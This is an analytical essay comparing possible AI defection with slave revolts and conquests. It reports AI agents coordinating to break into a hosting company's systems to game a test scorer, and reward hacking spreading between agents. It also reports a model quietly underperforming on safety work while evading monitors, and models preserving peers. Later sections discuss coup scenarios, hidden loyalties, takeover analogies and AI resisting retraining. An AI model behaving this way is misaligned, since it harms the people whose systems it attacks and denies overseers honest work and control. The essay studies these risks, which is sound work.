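The second agent did nothing, so the experiments involved no joint action. They are closer to a test of whether one subordinate would inform on another. Slaveholders depended on informers, and AI developers increasingly use models to check other models. A model that inflates another model's scores is a poor informer, even if it would also inflate a person's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

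In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began working together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside assessment for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* used about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

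The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one particular flaw. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave notes for each other in a shared software service.

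Something similar had happened in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking any other agent to upload it, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI wiped the board in early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had started new boards. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of them while the earlier board existed, which may help explain why the behaviour returned so quickly.

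The main board had more than 50 agents within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were instances of the research model, which OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

### How the agents divided the work

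The agent that started the main board was stuck on an impossible task and wanted ideas. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget of computing time. The first agent gave it a file of notes and let it take over. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

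It divided the problem of getting the automated scorer to accept a cheat into several lines of research, and hundreds of agents worked on them. Some agents started the attack on Hugging Face as a side project, to look for records that might show how the scorer worked. When one agent found a way in on 11 July, hundreds dropped their other work to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 percent joined. New coordinators gave each agent a part of the job.

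The agents also developed rules. They set up personal mailboxes, named an owner for each shared resource, and used the words "hold" and "veto" to stop others from interfering. After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, some began signing messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures only showed which messages came from the same agent, and at least one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it. They did not commit anyone to act, unlike the oaths that slaves swore or the round robins that sailors signed.

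The coordination often failed. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one announced a risky step but waited only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Others confidently predicted when their machines would restart and were wrong. Still, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

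### Volunteers and dissenters

Some of the agents' experiments required an agent to risk failing its own test. For example, agents learned about the scorer by arranging for information to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running, so the agent that took the risk could not benefit from the result. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing time left and urged them to volunteer. One told a reluctant agent to "please honor commit", and another asked for a volunteer willing to accept "permadeath". Several volunteers seem to have crashed or disabled themselves.

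This looks like the opposite of free riding, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no agent trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. But many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen their answer in a way the rules forbade and expected the scorer to fail them anyway. Recruiters used this as an argument for volunteering. The agent that first suggested one of these experiments decided not to run its own version, because it judged that the risk of failing its task outweighed the likely benefit. According to one OpenAI researcher, the company had also trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so some may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

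Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and did not take part. A third avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. In the clearest case of dissent, an agent asked on the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the plan.

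No agent reported the others to a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting the others, about 24 would have done so. The absence of reports is what one would expect if copies tended to respond alike. It is weak evidence of loyalty, because some agents thought reporting wasn't their job and others saw no easy way to reach anyone, whereas a slave who wanted to inform knew where to find the master.

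### What they wanted and how it ended

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Each attacker could have more than one motive.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
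| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

Most of the effort was unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

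At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the attack's leading coordinators that the investigators identified. The cause is unknown, though Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then, agents had run code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. On 27 June, a monitoring alert had led its staff to an earlier message board, but they had decided they didn't need to stop the test.

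A later group of agents rediscovered the board and also began signing their messages. The agents had no memory of one another's work, but the board kept their notes and customs after they stopped running. The prayer meetings in Jamaica similarly gave rebels an organisation that existed before any plot.

This account depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading because the transcripts were so long. It was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and accepting other agents' descriptions of themselves too readily, so it may have made the group look better organised than it was. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents other than OpenAI's have also improvised ways to share information. In a separate case, agents pooled their answers on a public wiki.

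### How cheating spread from one agent to another

Hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face attack within hours of seeing others do it, but we can't tell from the incident how much seeing others influenced them. Vaid (2026) tested this influence directly in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The paper covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model.

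Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a shared record of each other's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's successful cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

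In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33 percent of the team agents cheated. The main cause was a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. The agents who cheated after reading the sentence apparently took a description of the grading system as permission.

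Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. One reason may be that the record showed agents how to pass a test that honest code always failed. In one experiment, lone agents cheated more often after seeing a working cheat with no name on it, and attributing it to a teammate made no further difference. In another, agents copied a teammate's cheat more often than the same code presented as their own earlier attempt, which suggests that the teammate's example also mattered.

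Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always worked honestly. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This resembles Granovetter's crowd, in which people join once they see enough others do so. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

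### Warnings from honest agents

Warnings greatly reduced cheating if they came early. When an honest agent posted a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of cheaters fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. After three rounds in the large networks, the cheating rate was 12 percent with warnings and 30 percent without them.

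The same warning was much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After the warning, 82 percent of agents still cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if the record had no label. The warning also made almost no difference when it appeared as a note in the record. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a similar effect of timing in a separate randomised experiment. Agents cheated more when another agent admitted cheating and less when one was honest, but messages had no effect on agents that had already decided whether to cheat.

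The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A team of different models might therefore include some members that warn the rest, which a team of identical copies could lack. But Vaid planted most of the first cheats and studied only one kind of task. Copying a neighbour's answer also takes far less coordination than dividing up work, as agents did on OpenAI's message board.

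### Doing worse work without a plot

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. This behavior did not depend on agents seeing one another. OpenAI staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. They then gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. It completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the stated purpose was improving AI capabilities, but about 10 percent when it was safety.

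The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The model instead carried on but did less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful results, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

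Of these cases, this is the closest to correlated defection, which needs no messages between copies. But it is much milder, and more like slow work on a plantation than revolt. Each slave who worked slowly chose to, whereas training gave every instance of GPT-6 Astra the same tendency. The figures are averages, so some instances may have worked normally. But a company that used a thousand instances for safety research couldn't expect those to make up for the rest, because adding copies wouldn't change the average shortfall of nearly two-fifths.

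### Passing a test and seeking power

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke their instructions and took over other people's computers, but most of them were trying to get a passing score from OpenAI, so they needed OpenAI to keep running and grading the test. The investigators' classification of motives did not include avoiding shutdown, gaining independence or ruling over anyone. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others pass.

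Agents could use the same methods for other purposes. Two-thirds of the attackers in the sample sought infrastructure or credentials that might be useful later, and access to a company's systems is useful for almost any goal. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

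To seek power together, agents would have to keep cooperating toward a goal that outlasted their assigned tasks. The models in the peer-preservation experiments pursued a goal that nobody had assigned, since saving another agent's weights didn't help them finish their work, but each model acted alone. Hundreds of agents cooperated on OpenAI's message board, but they did so to pass a test.

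## Do war, arms and divided rulers carry over to AI?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no weapons, no authority over anyone and no allies in government. AI systems could gain all of these as states and companies give them more to do.

### How close are AI systems to military command?

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines military data and helps officers choose targets. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

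*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. One officer could hardly have checked them all, but if 50 were on duty at all times, each target could have had 72 minutes of one officer's attention. Speed alone therefore doesn't remove human control. The number of people checking matters more, as does whether they have any evidence besides what the system gives them.

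Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may become too fast for people to verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

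The US military is planning more automation. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a plan for AI agents to propose targets and reports continuing concern about how to govern them. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which can draw on earlier experience (Tucker, 2026, *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*). An internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating (DefenseScoop, December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

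Claude's role in Maven is still closer to a scout's than to that of the Mamluks, who had swords and could reach the sultan. A scout can lead an army into an ambush, but only if the general acts on his reports. Weapons that chose and attacked targets without human approval would be much closer to the Mamluks' position, though they would still need people to fuel and repair them. AI already resembles the Mamluks in one way, because an army that has scrapped its older systems can't easily give up the new one, just as a sultan who relied on one regiment couldn't easily purge it.

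### Does rivalry weaken supervision?

A foreign war could leave slaveholders with more soldiers, as in Britain's Caribbean colonies, or fewer, as in Cuba. Rivalry between states or companies could similarly increase or reduce the supervision of AI.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives reasons to expect less supervision of AI. They think armed forces will be cautious about deploying it at first, but that the threat of war could make using a poorly tested system seem like the lesser evil. A pandemic or natural disaster could also lead a head of state to deploy AI under emergency powers, with little legislative oversight.

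Companies also face a collective action problem. A developer that spends three extra months testing a model bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Jamaica's Assembly was in a similar position when it tried to get more British troops without promising to pay for them.

But rivalry also gives people reasons to supervise AI more closely. A general doesn't want weapons that the enemy can take over, and a company may lose customers if its agents break into other firms. Competitors can also gain by exposing each other's failures. Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden flaw in one developer's models doesn't affect every weapon. These arguments are plausible, but little direct evidence shows which effect is stronger.

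Rival states can sometimes agree on limits, though slowly. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The governments left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

The foreign ally who armed rebels in Saint-Domingue has a weaker counterpart in AI. A hostile state might hack its enemy's military AI systems or secretly train some of them to serve it. If those systems shared software, one weakness could expose most of them at once. But they would then serve the foreign state, like a garrison bribed by an enemy, and would gain nothing for themselves unless they had their own aims and the foreign state lost control of them.

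### How could a small group use AI to seize power?

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders or desert, as many of Leclerc's black troops did in 1802. In an April 2025 report, Forethought identifies three risk factors that could remove this check. All three require AI far more capable than the models of that time.

One is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI systems obey him. If the developer trained those systems to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, they might carry out an illegal order.

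Another is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have its models build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after that. Years later, armed forces might buy the resulting models without knowing whom they served. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until they can act on it, but Forethought judged the deception it had seen so far to be basic and easy to discover.

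The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few people with such access could use superhuman hacking to take over military machines they had never commanded. They could also use automated research and factories to build weapons without workers who might report them. They wouldn't need to defeat a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the fighting.

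AI could also help keep those other forces out. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers rely on and have it tell them all that the coup already has broad support. Turanshah's other troops had similar reasons to hesitate in 1250, but nobody could have given them all the same false advice at once.

In these coups people are using AI, so the systems may be perfectly loyal to whoever gives them orders. Divisions among their rulers helped the rebels of Saint-Domingue because the rebels could refuse to fight without being freed, and in 1793 French commissioners needed soldiers so badly that they offered freedom. A loyal AI system would fight without asking for anything, so a split among its rulers would bring it no concessions. Ordinary citizens would be worse off, because a leader would no longer need soldiers who might refuse to shoot them.

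AI systems with their own aims could use a human faction instead. They might pretend to be loyal while helping it win, then remove it once it depended on them. Forethought accepts that a coup's leaders might later lose power to "deceptively misaligned" systems, which hide aims their makers didn't intend. Something like this happened to Afonja at Ilorin, who encouraged armed slaves to join his revolt and was later killed by his own army. Until the AI systems turned on the faction, a coup with disloyal AI could look the same as one with loyal AI.

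The defences against these two dangers partly conflict. Training military AI to refuse illegal orders makes a human coup harder, but people then have to trust the system's judgement of what is illegal. Training it always to obey avoids that problem, but it would then carry out its commander's illegal orders too. Forethought prefers systems that can refuse, and command structures in which no single person controls enough of the systems to seize power.

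### Did Cortés conquer an empire with 500 men?

Rebels with a small share of a country's power can sometimes win if other people will fight for them. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the conquests of three Europeans to argue that a small AI group might take over the world.

| Conqueror | His own force | What he won | What else helped him |
|---|---|---|---|
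| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men in 1519 | Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1521 | Local enemies of the Aztecs; smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | The Inca capital, Cuzco | An Inca civil war, an epidemic and some Inca generals |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 | Local rivalries and better ships |

Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans' technology was better, but not by enough to explain these results. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He credits the Europeans' diplomacy and their experience of earlier conquests. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's conquest, which the Incas hadn't heard about.

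He suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. They would need only an advantage about as large as the conquistadors had, not miraculous weapons or irresistible powers of persuasion. They wouldn't have to be fully united either. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and he recruited the survivors.

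Matthew Barnett, who has also argued that AI systems might prefer trade to takeover, thought Kokotajlo had overlooked the importance of disease. Kokotajlo replied that an empire that had lost 90 percent of its people would still have been vastly stronger than the invaders on paper. Barnett thought Kokotajlo was badly underestimating the damage, because a society that had lost so many people and leaders might be unable to organise a defence. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption" but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

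Some of the evidence supports each side. Cortés had already taken the Aztec emperor hostage and was ruling through him before smallpox arrived, and no epidemic helped Albuquerque. But Albuquerque captured ports rather than empires, and the Portuguese achieved little in China or Japan. Kokotajlo says he didn't cherry-pick his cases, but a study of every European expedition would include many more failures.

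Historians Matthew Restall and David Carballo, both writing for Oxford University Press in 2021, raise a different objection. They reject the story that a few hundred Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, Restall writes that Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the attackers at the final siege. Most were Nahuas, from the same broad group of peoples as the Aztecs, and many had been Aztec subjects. After the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in late June 1521, tens of thousands of these allies went home. They returned in July, when the city was close to falling. Spanish campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years.

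This weakens the claim that a tiny force can conquer a huge one, because the force that took Tenochtitlan wasn't tiny. But it supports Kokotajlo's view that local allies were also crucial. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with those allies and dominated them too. People who accepted an AI system's help against a rival could make the same mistake.

However, the conquistadors were never the Aztecs' subordinates. They arrived from outside with their own weapons, and nobody in Mexico could have retrained or replaced them. Their conquest is better evidence of how a group of AIs might behave after escaping human control than of how it would escape.

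### Could legal rights make peace pay?

Another way to avoid a revolt is to give the subordinates something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They compare these rights to the ones companies already have.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI system is property. An owner whose system shares 40 percent of the owner's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. A capable system that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. They illustrate the result with made-up payoffs.

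| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they could have had. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects people to shut it down or retrain it. A treaty wouldn't solve the problem either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would help much, because people could withdraw it whenever it became burdensome.

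Small trades are easier to enforce. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could hold either side to the deal. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out the chance that trade will end early, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades were necessary. But if the chance is too high, no number of planned trades is enough. If each trade has a probability e of being the last, the expected number is 1/e and their expected value is 3/e. This is more than 5,000 only if

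e < 3/5,000 = 0.06 percent.

For an AI system that traded once a day, that means about a 20 percent chance each year that trading would end. If the AI thought confiscation or retraining was more likely than that, it would do better to attack, provided it expected to win. These payoffs are only illustrative, but they show that peace depends heavily on the AI believing that people will keep their word. Masters often gave subordinates little reason to trust them. The British, for example, recruited slaves on Tobago as soldiers and later sold them back into slavery.

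Each side also has to expect the other to trade. Let V be the total value of lasting trade to each side, and q the chance that the other side will trade and not attack. Trading is better than attacking if

qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q),

which means q > 1,000/(V − 4,000). If V is 6,000, each side has to be more than 50 percent sure of the other. If V is 14,000, 10 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting legal rights would help by showing that people intended to trade.

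A peaceful bargain can still be a bad one for people. In another of their examples, war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both are better off with any peace that gives each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning were 90 percent, it could expect 72 percent from war and people only 8 percent. Peace would still be possible, but people would get between 8 and 28 percent.

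Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. In India, for example, cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But neither group could copy itself or do all of the other's work.

### What would people still have to sell?

The bargain lasts only while people have something that AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to offer even if AI were better at every job. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. An AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers for the same reason.

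This argument could fail if the AI were short of energy instead. People need energy to live, and the AI could use it more efficiently than they do. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI's best strategy might then be to seize the power supply and let people starve.

They also accept that the bargain might fail if an AI system could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, or became so powerful that it could win a war while losing almost nothing. For safety, they would not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, or broad rights to privacy. They would also make the other rights conditional on duties, such as recording how the systems used their computing power. A system that owned property could at least lose it for breaking the rules. The maroons' treaties similarly gave them land and imposed duties.

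Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, opposes legal personhood for AI more generally. He argues that fines and the threat of being switched off may not deter an AI as punishment deters a person. A company could also set up an AI as a separate legal person, let it take risks and leave it to go bankrupt if something went wrong. An AI could also be copied into thousands of nearly identical legal persons overnight. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib discusses how to tell one AI from another and whether companies could profitably make AIs with rights.

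Public opinion is another obstacle. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered American voters wanted AI always to remain a tool under human control, and only 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights. Companies would also have to give up some of their property, and might demand compensation as British slave owners did.

### Where the comparison breaks down

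Runaway slaves could live in forests and mountains without their masters' help, but an AI system needs chips, electricity, cooling and people to repair the machines. Salib and Goldstein point out that people currently own all the computers. They also suggest that people could build an emergency system to cripple production of advanced AI chips. Using it might harm a rebellious AI far more than people, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware.

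This gives people an advantage that slaveholders lacked, but it doesn't fully protect them. An escaped model could run on rented or stolen machines. Businesses and hospitals might rely on the same data centres as the AI, so a general shutdown would disrupt them too. If robots could one day build and repair the hardware, people would lose much of this advantage.

The source of the rebels' aims is also different. Enslaved people wanted freedom without being taught to, and their masters couldn't train the wish out of them. Developers shape what an AI system pursues, so successful training could remove its reason to revolt. Salib and Goldstein expect training to fail at this by default, but even then the system might not want freedom in any human sense. They imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It would resist retraining because that would stop it from finding more primes,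 but it might willingly follow orders that helped it find them.

Enslaved people also had a just cause, because nobody had the right to own them. With AI systems, nobody knows whether they can suffer or have interests that anyone could violate. Brakel reports that more than a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet when Anthropic retired it. The Sentience Institute, which campaigns for the legal recognition of sentient beings, thinks personhood could protect any AI systems that can suffer. Brakel objects to comparisons between AI rights and women's suffrage. He argues that the history of legal personhood is largely one of societies recognising people they had excluded, and that it would be a bitter irony if companies used it to escape responsibility for their products.

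Salib and Goldstein accept that the welfare of AI systems may eventually matter, but they base their proposal on human safety so that it doesn't depend on whether AI welfare matters. The answer still affects how people should use the history of slavery. Preventing AI systems from revolting wrongs nobody if they have no interests, but if they do, copying slaveholders' methods of control could repeat part of slavery's injustice, and a fair bargain would have moral as well as practical advantages.

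### Are slave revolts too remote to inform forecasts?

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a group of similar past events whose success rate gives a first estimate. One could object that slave revolts are far too different from AI defection to serve as one, because an AI can run in many places at once and its developers can directly change how it thinks, neither of which was possible with enslaved people.

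The estimated odds of success would also depend largely on which cases were chosen. A handful of famous uprisings suggest far better odds than slave revolts in general, and Kokotajlo's three conquistadors all succeeded. There is no obvious rule for deciding which group applies to AI, so the objection is convincing about the odds.

History can still test general claims about how revolts work. The rebels in Berbice lost even though they outnumbered their rulers, so numbers alone aren't enough. The Mamluks show that a small group can seize a state. A single counterexample like these can refute a general claim, but it doesn't show how often the claim fails. Kokotajlo uses his own cases in this limited way, calling them suggestive while admitting that they prove nothing about AI.

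Even a well-supported mechanism carries over to AI only if its assumptions still hold. For example, the rule that larger plots are easier to betray depends on plotters deciding separately whether to inform, and copies of one model might not decide separately.
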